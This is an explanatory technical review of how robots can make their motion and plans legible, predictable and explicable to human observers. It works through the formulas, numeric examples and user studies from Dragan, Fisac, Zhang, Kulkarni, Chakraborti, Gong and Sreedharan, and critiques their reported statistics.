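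The ratings differed greatly between the performers, which the average does not show. The dot's direct movement matched people's expectations better than its exaggerated one (p < 0.001). The article also counts the human as a success, but the adjusted p it prints is 0.28, far from significant, and the thesis repeats the figure. The prediction failed for HERB, whose exaggerated movement matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one.

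The drawings help explain why. People expected the dot and the human to move in a straight line, but for HERB some drew straight lines and others drew curves much like the exaggerated path. Five more people were then asked what they would expect HERB to do, and each gave a different answer. Two expected its hand to come in from the right, one because they thought the hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object, and the second because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. Of the remaining three, one expected HERB to move one joint at a time, one expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and one expected it to push against the other object for support.

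A little experience with the robot may bring these expectations closer together. Dragan showed 16 people a direct reach by HERB towards an object in another place, then asked which of the two original movements better matched what they expected. About 70% of the answers favoured the direct one (reported p = 0.0251). A one-sided test gives that value for 22 answers out of 32, but 0.105 for 11 out of 16, so each person apparently answered twice. Two answers from one person are weaker evidence than answers from two people.

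### The unknown cost function

The failure with HERB shows how much expectation match depends on the assumed cost function. That function was squared speed, which favours a straight line. The people watching HERB were thinking about the size of its hand, its stiff joints and how cautious it would be. For them the direct path was not the lowest-cost one, so its high score was a poor measure of how well it matched their expectations. Legibility uses the same cost function and is open to the same error, although HERB's exaggerated reach did help people guess its goal.

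Dragan and Srinivasa call "finding C" an open challenge. One approach is to have the observer demonstrate the movements she expects, then use *inverse optimal control* to look for a cost function that those demonstrations minimize. Dragan found this workable for robots with few moving parts, such as a mobile base, but intractable for an arm with many joints. For arms, Dragan's thesis instead adapts single demonstrations to new situations. Another approach is to keep the robot's cost function unchanged and let people get used to how the robot moves. Early results were encouraging for fairly natural movements and much less so for unnatural ones.

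Later researchers have increasingly replaced hand-written costs with learned models. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes work that trains a model of the observer on data about how people infer goals, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* suggests using demonstrations and feedback to build the model of expectations. However, *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* still assumes that the most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost, typically the shortest.

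### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested whether any of this helps a person get work done, which ratings of videos don't show. They had 18 people prepare tea orders with HERB. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. The person could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

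Every participant worked with three kinds of motion. The functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. It came from a planner that samples positions at random, so the arm twisted on the way. The direct motion, which the study calls predictable, had the lowest total squared speed, and the legible motion exaggerated the reach. All three motions took the same amount of time. Each round had four orders, and the researchers analysed the third, in which the robot could be reaching for either of two cups that stood close together.

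People took 33% less time to work out the right cup with the legible motion than with the direct motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took much longer with functional motion than with either (p < 0.0001). However, the functional trajectory used was the least legible of several generated, so the result exaggerates how badly such planners usually do. In the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over direct motion.

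Not all of the time saved carried over to the task. Fifteen people finished sooner with the legible motion than with the direct one, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In the recordings, some people guessed the cup early, then glanced back at the robot to make sure. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. Participants' ratings of trust, comfort and fluency did not differ significantly between the two motions. However, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust.

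The researchers had hypothesized that people would rate the direct motion as closer to their expectations, but people tended to rate the legible motion higher on this too. Ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (r = 0.91). Some participants even described the direct motion as inefficient, or said that it first headed for the wrong cup, which it had not. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who find a motion easy to work with come to believe they would have expected it. They support this with the 16-person comparison, in which people only had to watch and mostly chose the direct motion. If they are right, asking people after a shared task whether the robot was predictable is a poor way to measure how well its motion matched their expectations. It is safer to have them commit to an expectation first, as the people who drew paths for the video study did.

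### Foreseeing the rest of a plan

In the tea task, the person needed to know the robot's goal. In other tasks she knows the goal and has to work out the order of the steps. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the *t-predictability* of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal G and the starting state S gives to the rest of the plan after seeing its first t actions:

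P_t = P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a_1, …, a_t).

Under the noisy-rational model, and with costs that add up from one action to the next, this becomes

P_t = exp(−β × cost of the actual completion) / Σ exp(−β × cost of c), where the sum is over every completion c that achieves the goal.

At t = 0 the observer has seen nothing and must predict the whole plan. The lowest-cost plan then scores highest, and all plans for the task rank in the same order as under expectation match. Once she has seen an action, the ranking can change. The cost of the prefix cancels, as in the legibility formula, so a wasteful opening doesn't lower the score, and can raise it if only one sensible way to finish remains.

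Suppose a robot starts at (0,0) on a grid and has to deliver mail to desk A at (−1,4), desk B at (0,1) and desk C at (1,4). Each step costs 1, and β = 1. The shortest plans visit B first and take seven steps in total. But from B, the robot can finish with A then C or C then A in six steps, so the observer can't tell which it will choose. If the robot goes to A first instead, it can finish with C then B in six steps or B then C in eight, and the shorter finish is much more likely.

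| Order | Total steps | Probability of the whole plan at the start | Probability of the rest after the first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 7 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B | 11 | 0.009 | 0.88 |

Almost nobody would predict the A, C, B plan at the start, but after one delivery, the rest of it is easier to predict than the rest of the other plan. The planner achieves this by choosing both the opening actions and the ones that follow. A planner that maximises legibility has less freedom, because the goal it must convey is fixed. For continuous motion, Fisac and colleagues show that the same principle favours positions from which any departure from the best remaining path is heavily penalised. A robot choosing between two passages would take the narrower one, because there are fewer ways to move through it.

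To find the best plan, a program has to add up all the completions in the denominator, and n remaining targets can be ordered in n! ways. Inefficient completions contribute little, so Fisac and colleagues sum only the few most efficient ones, which a standard route-planning algorithm can find without listing the rest. They tested this on 270 random layouts, using only the two most efficient completions. The shortcut gave the same plan as the full calculation in 242 layouts for t = 1 and in 263 for t = 2. Where the plans differed, the shortcut's plan averaged 99% of the best possible score and never fell below 89.5%.

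This definition is strict because the observer has to foresee all of the agent's remaining behaviour. Other definitions relax this requirement or measure predictability differently. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a prefix a higher score when it leaves fewer possible completions, which amounts to treating all completions as equally likely. *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (2024) has the observer predict only the next action or state. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) uses labels for the current and next task. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for an observer who is unsure of the agent's model. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics Through Entropy Rate Minimization* uses no model of the observer and trains agents to balance high reward against low randomness in their trajectories.

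### Can people complete the plan?

Fisac and colleagues recruited 242 people online and analysed the answers of the 200 who passed attention checks. Each participant was shown three virtual robots that had to visit five or six targets. One robot took the shortest route, one planned for t = 1 and one for t = 2. Each participant watched the robots visit zero, one or two targets, the same number every time, and then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them.

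The model's probabilities, computed with β = 1, correlated at 0.87 with the share of people who got the order right in each layout and condition. People guessed most accurately when the robot planned for the number of targets they saw. Those who had seen none did best with the shortest route, and those who had seen one did best with the robot that planned for t = 1 (p < 0.001 in both cases). Those who had seen two did slightly better with the robot that planned for t = 2 than with the one that planned for t = 1, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.56). The researchers picked layouts where planning ahead for the observer should help most, so the benefit in an average layout is probably smaller.

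The formula doesn't penalise a wasteful opening, but it bothered people. Even among those who saw two targets, some called the robot that planned for t = 2 "misleading" or complained of its "weird starting points". One participant who saw fewer wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." The robot that planned for t = 1 was the best received overall. Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising a weighted mix of several values of t, which would also help when the robot can't know how much of its plan a person has seen. They leave the choice of weights open.

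The researchers then tested 14 people in person with a real robot that drove to five targets projected on the floor. Each participant steered a toy robot by smartphone and had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before the large robot did, to switch off an alarm at each. This required working out the large robot's order early. Participants succeeded more often when the large robot planned for t = 1 than when it took the shortest route (p < 0.001), and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the t = 1 robot. The researchers took the four layouts from the online experiment and deliberately included some where online participants had predicted the shortest route more accurately.

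## Explicability: fitting what the observer expected

A robot that has to darken a room can close the blinds, switch off the lights or smash the bulbs. If it has trouble moving around, smashing the nearest bulb may take the least effort. The person who gave the order knows the goal but not that the robot has trouble moving, so she will think something has gone wrong. Yu Zhang and colleagues use this example in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, which introduced explicability as a measure. The paper was a 2015 preprint and appeared at a robotics conference in 2017.

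Expectation match has the same purpose, but it needs a guess at the observer's cost function, which is harder to make for plans of many different actions than for motion. Zhang and colleagues allow the observer's model to differ from the agent's model in any way. The robot looks for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × distance(π, expected plan).

The cost comes from the robot's model, and the expected plan comes from the observer's model. The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to meet the observer's expectations. Suppose the robot's lowest-cost plan has a cost of 10 and a distance of 0.6 from the expected plan, and another plan has a cost of 13 and a distance of 0.1. The totals are 10 + 0.6α and 13 + 0.1α, so the robot switches to the second plan once α exceeds 6.

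The robot doesn't know which plan the observer expects, so Zhang and colleagues use people's judgments to estimate the distance between that plan and the robot's own, without reconstructing the observer's model.

### Labelling actions with tasks

They assume that people make sense of a plan by connecting its actions to larger tasks, so that a reach, a grip and a lift become "picking up the cup". A labeller watches the plan one action at a time and names the task or tasks that each action seems to serve. If she can't think of any, she leaves the label empty, which marks the action as inexplicable. The score is

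explicability = actions with a non-empty label / all actions.

In the paper's example, a rover moves between nine numbered squares. It has to put a resource into an empty storage area and observe two marked squares. The labeller thinks in terms of three tasks: collect, store and observe. The rover starts on square 5. A resource is next to it on square 4, and the storage area is just beyond, on square 3. At each step the labeller also writes down which task she expects next.

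| What the rover does | Task it seems to serve | Task expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on 5 | Start | Collect |
| Moves to 4 | Collect | Store |
| Loads the resource | Collect | Store |
| Moves to 1 | Observe | Store |
| Moves back to 4 | None | None |

The move to square 1 surprises her, since the storage area was right there, but she can still explain it because one of the squares to be observed is next to square 1. She can't explain why the rover then goes straight back without observing anything. Three of its four actions have a label, so its explicability up to this point is 0.75.

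The last column gives the paper's measure of predictability, the share of steps at which the labeller correctly named the next task or correctly expected no further task. The starting position counts as a step, and a step with no current task scores nothing. Only her first guess was right, so the predictability is 1/5, or 0.2. The rover's behaviour made sense to her most of the time, but she could rarely tell what it would do next.

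### Teaching a planner the labels

A planner considers far too many plans for people to label them all. Zhang and colleagues train a *conditional random field*, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence together rather than one item at a time:

P(labels | plan) = (1/Z) × Π Φ(features, neighbouring labels).

Each factor Φ is a positive number, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training makes Φ larger for combinations that are common in people's labels. Because a factor covers neighbouring labels, the model can learn that the same move has a different meaning after loading than after observing. The features can include the action, the resulting state, how smooth the motion is, and how close the robot is to the person.

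The robot can use the trained model to choose among existing plans or to guide the search for a new one. When the planner reaches an intermediate state during a search, it sketches a rough way to finish from there. It adds the sketch to the steps already chosen, has the model label the result, and computes both scores. It then combines the scores with the usual estimate of remaining cost to decide which state to explore next.

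The first tests used a simulated rover whose hidden goals were extra squares that the observer did not know it had to visit. A program stood in for the observer and left an action's label empty whenever the action did not shorten the remaining plan for the publicly known goal. On new problems, the trained model's predicted scores were mostly between half and one and a half times the true scores. Despite this wide margin, the guided planner produced significantly more explicable plans than an ordinary planner. The comparison excluded problems on which the ordinary planner already did well.

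The plans also became longer. The paper's text reports an increase of about 10%, but its table for plans guided by the predictability score shows the average rising from 23.1 to 24.6 steps, or 6.5%. The increase ranged from under 1% to nearly 12% across six trials.

A second test involved people and a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. If a heavy block stood on the table, the plan that took the least effort might be to leave it there and stack two light ones on top, even when moving the heavy block would take fewer actions. To an observer, the extra actions looked unnecessary.

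Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems, one from the guided planner and one from a planner that only minimised cost. The average explicability computed from their labels was 0.98 for the guided planner and 0.78 for the other. They also rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10, and the averages were 9.65 and 6.92 respectively (p < 0.001 for both differences).

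This shows that the method can learn one misunderstanding well enough to plan around it. The researchers chose problems where the optimal plan was likely to look odd. The only task label was "building tower", so the labellers just had to decide whether each action seemed to help build the tower.

Chakraborti and colleagues object to the labelling, since a person may be able to say what an action is for without having expected it. For example, anyone can see that smashing the light bulbs serves the task of darkening the room, so this plan could get a perfect score on the measure it was meant to motivate.

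### Expected plans, distances and costs

Other definitions compare the robot's plan with the plans the observer would expect. The strictest, from Chakraborti and colleagues' survey, counts a plan as explicable if it achieves the goal in the robot's model and is also in the set of solutions in the observer's model. If the observer expects the robot to plan perfectly, that set contains only the plans that are optimal in her model. Few robots can guarantee a plan in that set when they don't know her model exactly, so in practice explicability is a matter of degree.

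Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, measure how far a plan is from the nearest member of the set. They use three distances, all between 0 and 1. The simplest compares the sets of actions:

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan).

The second applies the same formula to *causal links*. A link consists of an action, a fact it makes true, and the next action, which needs that fact. The third compares the two sequences of states step by step and averages the differences, counting each extra step in the longer plan as a complete mismatch.

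A single distance can miss what matters to people. Suppose a self-driving car changes lane in three small sideways moves and then switches on its indicator, when drivers expect the indicator first. The actual and expected plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is zero. If a state consists of the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the two state sequences differ completely at the first three steps and agree at the fourth, so the state distance is 0.75.

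To find out how the distances relate to people's judgments, Kulkarni and colleagues had 20 licensed drivers mark each action in simulated plans as explicable or not. The drivers also answered eight questions about how the car should behave, and all 20 thought it should signal before changing lanes. The researchers added the majority answers to the observer's model but left out two questions because opinion was split.

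A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, accounted for 90% of the variation in people's scores for car plans and 75% for a delivery robot. A linear model, which adds up the distances with fixed weights, accounted for only 54% and 31%.

A planner then used the learned score on 13 new driving problems, and ten people scored its plans higher than the optimal plans on all 13. Its plans were suboptimal on seven of the problems, but on the other six it found another optimal plan that was easier to understand.

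Searching for explicable plans is hard because the score can fall as well as rise as actions are added. For example, if a car turns left, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator, its score is 1 after two actions and 2/3 after three. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that a search therefore can't simply keep the opening actions that look closest to an expected plan. Kulkarni and colleagues set a cost limit and keep searching for better plans after finding the first.

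An observer also judges a plan before it is finished, and Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so. An optimistic observer accepts a prefix if at least one completion would give a plan she expects, while a pessimistic observer accepts it only if every possible completion would. Suppose she expects a delivery robot to carry a full cup and a laptop separately, and the robot puts the cup on its tray. The optimist accepts this prefix, but the pessimist does not accept it as long as the robot could still add the laptop.

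A third approach uses cost. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a robot's best plan is inexplicable if it costs more in the observer's model than the best plan she can think of. The size of the gap then serves as the score:

cost difference = cost of π in the observer's model − lowest cost in the observer's model.

This measure compares only the plans' costs. If the observer expects a robot to go clockwise round a building and it goes the other way, which is one step longer, the cost difference is only 1, though the two routes may have no action in common. The cost difference is also infinite for any plan the observer believes to be impossible, so it can't rank two such plans, though a plan distance still can.

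The definitions therefore demand different kinds of knowledge about the observer.

| Measure | What the robot needs to know about the observer |
|---|---|
| Action labels | How people label example plans; no explicit model |
| Membership in the expected set | Her whole model and how well she plans |
| Fixed plan distance | Her expected plans and which differences matter to her |
| Learned plan distance | Her expected plans and people's scores for example plans |
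| Cost difference | Her whole model, including what she thinks each action costs |

Learning a score from labels requires the least knowledge of the observer's model, which makes it attractive when that model is unknown, but the score doesn't show which of the observer's beliefs is wrong. A robot with an explicit model of those beliefs can find the mistake and explain it to the observer.

### Explaining instead of conforming

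In *model reconciliation*, the robot keeps its optimal plan and explains it by giving the observer a set of corrections to her model that make the plan optimal there too. The smallest such set is a *minimally complete explanation*. It leaves out any difference between the two models that doesn't affect the plan, so her model may still be wrong in many other ways.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a rescue robot in a damaged building. The commander outside has an old map and expects the robot to take a corridor that is now blocked. The robot can take a short cut through collapsed walls if it explains the blockage and two new openings. It can also clear rubble from another corridor, which takes more work but requires explaining only the blockage. Even this more explicable plan needs some explanation, because the plan the commander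 expected is impossible.

Their planner chooses the plan and the explanation together by minimising

length of E + w × (cost of π − cost of the robot's best plan).

Both costs come from the agent's model. The paper calls the weight w α, but a large α in Zhang and colleagues' formula favours conforming, whereas a large w here favours explaining. In the mazes used in a study with people, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. If these averages described a single problem, the totals would be 2.5 for the best plan, 1 + 3w for the compromise and 10.5w for the explicable plan. The robot would conform for w below 0.13, compromise for w between 0.13 and 0.5, and explain itself fully for w above 0.5.

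The planner has to search through possible versions of the observer's model, and each version is a new planning problem. The test problems took at most 45 seconds with two differences between the models, but the slowest took more than an hour and a half with ten.

Twenty-seven people played the commander in a game. They saw a plan on a map that might be out of date, and earned points for judging correctly whether the plan was the best possible. They could spend a few points on an explanation. As expected, people asked for one less often when the plan was explicable, but they still asked about a third of the time, even though the plan was the best one on their own map. The large penalty for approving an impossible plan may have encouraged this. The result also suggests that people can't always recognise the best plan in their own model, although both the set-based and cost-based definitions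 assume they can.

The compromise plans drew about as many requests as the robot's best plans. The robot had less to explain each time, but the plans didn't look any more sensible to the people watching. These results come from only 25 cases, and the paper's counts are hard to follow. It reports 447 cases, although 27 people with 12 maps each would produce 324.

A shorter explanation isn't always easier for the person to understand. The published version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2019), acknowledges that length is only a proxy for how hard an explanation is to understand and send. When a robot has a poor radio link or its commander is busy, doing what the person expects may be the only practical option. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that this can also become deception if the robot reinforces a belief it knows to be false.

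*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) treats a disagreement about the state of the world as a false belief held by the user, which the robot has to recognise. A robot's behaviour can also correct beliefs without words. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) drops the assumption that the observer's model stays fixed while she watches, so an action that surprises her early on may make a later one easier to accept.

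### Explicable policies

All these planners assume that actions have certain outcomes. When chance plays a part, an agent needs a *policy*, a rule that tells it what to do in every state, and the same policy can produce many different trajectories. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, extend explicability to agents that learn a policy by *reinforcement learning*, which means by trial and error with rewards. Their agent maximises

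expected reward − λ × KL(agent's trajectories ‖ expected trajectories).

KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, it is the logarithm of the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the agent's policy to its probability in the observer's model, averaged over the trajectories the agent produces. It is zero only when the two distributions match.

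A simpler score would be the average probability that the observer gives to the agent's trajectories, but it leads to different behaviour. Suppose she expects the left route with probability 0.6 and the right with 0.4. The simpler score is highest, at 0.6, if the agent always goes left. The divergence is then 0.51, and falls to zero only if the agent goes left 60% of the time. Gong and Zhang want this match because they count behaviour as less explicable if it occurs either more or less often than expected. The drawback is that the agent has a reason to behave randomly when the observer is merely unsure which route it takes.

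Computing the divergence seems to require both what the observer thinks the agent will do and how she thinks the world works. Gong and Zhang show that the agent can replace both with a single learned function, u. People watch pairs of short clips and say which is more expected, and the model assumes

P(first clip is more expected) = exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the totals of u over each clip. The agent then adds λu to its ordinary reward. It also gets a bonus for randomness in its own actions and in the surroundings. The second bonus draws it towards places where outcomes depend more on luck, because its choices there make less difference to what the observer sees.

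In four simulated navigation tasks, the method had the highest explicability score of the four methods tested, and its reward was always within two points of the best. A negated divergence can't exceed zero, but the reported explicability scores are around 90, so they must be on another scale and are useful only for comparison.

In two of the tasks, the simulated observer thought the agent would slip on ice and cope well with sand, but it actually handled ice well. The agent took the sandy route the observer expected when sand was only slower than ice, but took the ice when it risked getting stuck in the sand.

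Gong and Zhang also tested the method with people, in a simulated drive on a sleety day. The car in front braked suddenly. Braking worked badly on the slippery road, but 12 of 14 people who helped train the system expected it to work. An agent trained only on the task reward swerved at once. An agent trained only on people's expectations braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The explicable agent braked first, then changed lane.

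Eleven other people rated the three agents from 1 to 10. The explicable agent averaged 7.6, the one trained on expectations 5.9, and the one trained on the task reward 5.0 (F(2, 30) = 3.665, p = 0.037). The test shows a difference among the three but not which pairs differ. It also treats the 33 ratings as independent, although each person gave three.

### Limits on the price of conforming

The agent in the sleet ended up safe because λ had a suitable value. In a weighted sum, enough explicability can outweigh any loss, and the right weight is hard to guess because the two quantities have different scales. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, give the example of a robot that hands a box to someone who expects it in the nearest spot, beside a cup. If the cup is full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock, but only the robot can see whether it is full.

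They replace the weight with a limit. The robot chooses the policy with the highest return in the observer's model, subject to

return in the agent's model ≥ δ × best possible return in the agent's model.

The *return* is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. If the best return is 100 and δ is 0.9, the robot may give up at most 10 to meet her expectations. The rule has to hold from every state, so the robot can't get into a bad position and then measure its loss from there. The rule also requires positive returns, because if the best return were −100, the minimum allowed would be −90, which no policy could reach.

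There may be no single policy that is best for the observer from every starting state. The solution is then a *Pareto set*. A permitted policy belongs to this set if every other permitted policy that does better in some state does worse in another. To find the set, the program first discards any action that would break the limit even if the robot behaved perfectly afterwards. It then starts from the robot's best policy and changes one action at a time, always to one that is no better for the robot. It abandons a line of search once the return falls too low. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang prove that this method finds the whole set, and they also offer a faster search that returns one member.

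Their guarantee concerns average return, and they assume that unsafe behaviour will make that average low. This assumption fails for rare accidents. A policy that returns 100 in 99% of cases and −500 in the other 1% has an average return of 94, so it meets a minimum of 90. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) sets separate limits on safety risk and lost performance. The method is for agents that are still learning, and it aims to keep the risk low both during and after training.

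## One Bayesian observer for all three measures

The measures described so far assume different observers. Legibility assumes that the office manager considers several possible errands, including the true one. Predictability assumes that she already knows the goal. Most versions of explicability give her a single model of the robot, which may be wrong. The scores also come in different units, so a planner can't sensibly weigh them against each other.

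Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) derive all three measures from one observer. As before, she updates several hypotheses about the robot by Bayes' rule, but she also allows that all of them may be wrong.

### The unknown-model hypothesis

That possibility is itself a hypothesis, called the *unknown-model hypothesis* or M0. An *open-world observer*, unlike a closed-world one, gives it some probability from the start. The other hypotheses, such as a coffee run and a mail run, are called *explicit*.

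Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for M0, which is hard to specify because M0 describes no particular robot. Sreedharan and colleagues give every possible trace the same small probability under M0, including the traces that the explicit hypotheses allow. In effect, they treat the unknown robot as one that acts at random. They also assume that the manager gives M0 a lower prior than the explicit hypotheses.

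The manager's belief in M0 rises when she sees bizarre behaviour, which is improbable under every explicit hypothesis, and falls when she sees ordinary behaviour, which is much more probable under some explicit hypothesis than under M0. In the earlier example, bizarre behaviour left a closed-world manager 91% sure of a coffee run. If she also considers M0, with a prior of 0.02 and a probability of 0.05 for the same behaviour, her belief in coffee falls to 32% and her belief in M0 rises to 65%.

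Sreedharan and colleagues call the robot's task a *generalized human-aware planning problem*. It consists of the agent's model, the observer's hypotheses (including M0), her priors, the likelihood of each trace under each hypothesis, and a cost function. A solution is a trace that the robot can carry out and that has the lowest cost. The cost function may depend on anything, including what the observer believes at each step. For all three measures it has the same form:

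cost of a trace = Σ αᵢ × (1 − score of the prefix after i steps).

The designer chooses the weights αᵢ, which can't be negative. High early weights favour a robot that scores well from the start, and a weight of zero means the score at that step doesn't matter.

### Three scores from one belief

Explicability is the probability left on the explicit hypotheses:

explicability(prefix) = Σ P(h | prefix), where the sum is over every hypothesis h except M0.

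This equals 1 − P(M0 | prefix). Behaviour is explicable if the manager can put it down to something she had already thought of.

Legibility adds up fewer hypotheses:

legibility(prefix) = Σ P(h | prefix), where the sum is over every explicit hypothesis h that shares the true feature of the agent's model.

The feature is often the goal, but it can be anything in the model, such as whether the robot can carry a heavy box. Several hypotheses may share a feature. If the manager has two hypotheses with the coffee goal, one where the robot's battery is full and one where it is low, both count towards the legibility of that goal. If none of her hypotheses has the true feature, its legibility is zero whatever the robot does, as when the goal is coffee but she has only considered mail and rubbish.

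Predictability is the probability of the completion that the robot actually carries out:

predictability(prefix) = Σ P(completion | prefix, h) × P(h | prefix), where the sum is over every hypothesis h, including M0.

The paper's formula uses the prior P(h) where probability theory requires the posterior P(h | prefix), because the manager has already seen the prefix. This is presumably a slip, since the paper describes the observer as updating her beliefs first.

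### Four opening moves

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the measures with four routes through the office, without giving probabilities. The first follows the best way to both the coffee and the mail. The second turns towards the coffee. The third is a poor way to reach either, but leaves the robot with one obvious way to continue. The fourth is such a long detour that the robot can no longer reach the mail. They rate the first two routes as explicable, the second as legible and the third as predictable. A planner that assumes a closed-world observer would choose the detour to signal that the robot is going for coffee.

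An invented example with numbers shows how one set of beliefs produces such different ratings. The robot is on a coffee run and has four possible opening moves. It can take a corridor shared by both errands (S), turn to the coffee side (C), turn to the mail side (M) or set off on a long detour (D). Each hypothesis gives the moves these probabilities:

| Opening move | Coffee run | Mail run | M0 |
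|---|---|---|---|
| S, shared corridor | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.25 |
| C, coffee side | 0.380 | 0.019 | 0.25 |
| M, mail side | 0.019 | 0.381 | 0.25 |
| D, long detour | 0.001 | 0 | 0.25 |

After seeing the detour, a closed-world manager with a prior of 0.5 for each errand computes the probability of a coffee run as (0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0), which is 1. The detour has a probability of only 0.001 on a coffee run, but it is impossible on a mail run, so she is certain of coffee. An open-world manager with priors of 0.49 for coffee, 0.49 for mail and 0.02 for M0 computes (0.49 × 0.001) / (0.49 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.25), or about 0.09, and assigns the other 0.91 to M0.

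Calculating predictability also requires the possible completions. Suppose that after S there is one route to each goal, after C there are two equally likely routes to the coffee and one to the mail, and after D there is only one route. M0 again gives all the completions equal probability. After C, the predictability of the coffee route that the robot takes is 0.93 × ½ + 0.05 × 0 + 0.02 × ⅓, or about 0.47.

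| Opening move | Legibility, closed world | Legibility, open world | Explicability | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

For the open-world manager, the shared corridor is the most explicable opening, the turn to the coffee side is the most legible, and the detour is the most predictable. After the detour, she thinks something is probably wrong with the robot, but she knows where it will go next because it has only one way to go.

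In the shared corridor, the manager's uncertainty about the goal limits predictability. If she knew the errand, she could predict the rest of the route perfectly, but because she doesn't, she gives it a probability of only 0.50. M0 has little effect on predictability here. Without it, the three values would be 0.50, 0.48 and 1.00.

The example also shows why the printed formula can't be right. After the robot turns to the coffee side, weighting the hypotheses by their priors gives each coffee route a probability of 0.25 and the mail route 0.50. The manager would then think the mail route was the most likely, despite having just become 93% sure of a coffee run.

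All three scores are now probabilities held by the same person, so a designer can add them up in one cost function. With equal weights, the turn to the coffee side is best overall, although it is best on only one of the three measures. The designer still has to judge how to weight them. If the manager only needs to keep out of the robot's way, predictability may be the only measure that matters, and the detour would be a good choice.

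### How legibility depends on explicability

Legibility can never exceed explicability. Both are sums of posterior probabilities, which can't be negative. Explicability covers all the explicit hypotheses, while legibility covers only those that share the true feature. Leaving terms out of the sum can lower it but can't raise it, so

legibility(prefix) ≤ explicability(prefix).

Behaviour with low explicability therefore also has low legibility, or as Sreedharan and colleagues put it, "Inexplicable plans are also illegible." The two scores are equal when every explicit hypothesis that still has nonzero probability shares the true feature, as happens after the detour.

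Explicable behaviour, however, need not be legible. The shared corridor has an explicability of 0.99 but a legibility of only 0.50, because it fits both errands. Turning to the mail side has an explicability of 0.98 but a legibility of 0.05, because it looks to the manager like a normal mail run. Explicability requires only that she can explain the behaviour, even if her explanation is false.

The result relies on leaving M0 out of the legibility sum. Sreedharan and colleagues justify this by saying that M0 isn't an explicit model in the observer's mind. A manager who suspects a fault might still think that the faulty robot is trying to fetch coffee, but this framework would have to represent that belief as another explicit hypothesis.

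In planning, the inequality can partly replace the trust region, the cap on trajectory cost that Dragan and Srinivasa used to prevent endless exaggeration, because it makes exaggeration counterproductive once the observer starts to doubt all her hypotheses. Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, found this effect in a simulated maze with two goals. An agent that maximised legibility first moved away from both goals to make clear which one it was heading for. When Miura and Zilberstein added a random agent to the observer's hypotheses and penalised her belief in it, the detour became smaller.

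### Other plans and other explanations

Explicability also depends on what else the robot could have done. Suppose the manager has a single explicit hypothesis, with a prior of 0.98 and β = 1, and sees the robot take a route that costs 6 more than the best one. Suppose M0 gives this route a probability of 0.01. If the best route is the only serious alternative, the explicability of the robot's choice is 0.92. If there are also ten routes that cost only 1 more than the best, explicability falls to 0.72, because the robot has passed up many more routes that are better than the one it took.

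The Bayesian version reflects this change because the probabilities of all traces under a hypothesis add up to one, so each new plan leaves less probability for the plan the robot chose. A fixed distance from the nearest expected plan would not reflect it.

The argument requires M0's probability for the route to stay the same, however. If M0 covers only the routes that exist in the building, opening up new ones lowers that probability too. Suppose M0 and the explicit hypothesis cover the same routes, and give each route a weight of exp(−β × cost). Then

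P(route | explicit hypothesis) / P(route | M0) = weight of the route / average weight of all the routes.

Adding a better route lowers the observed route's explicability only if the added route's weight is above the current average. This is always so when the observed route is at least as likely under the explicit hypothesis as under M0, because the observed route's weight is then at least average and the better route's weight is higher. When the observed route is less likely under the explicit hypothesis than under M0, adding a better route can raise its explicability. For example, if there are two routes, with costs 4 and 6, the explicability of the cost-6 route is 0.92. Adding three routes of cost 5 raises it to 0.94, because the probability of the cost-6 route falls by about half under the explicit hypothesis but by more than half under M0.

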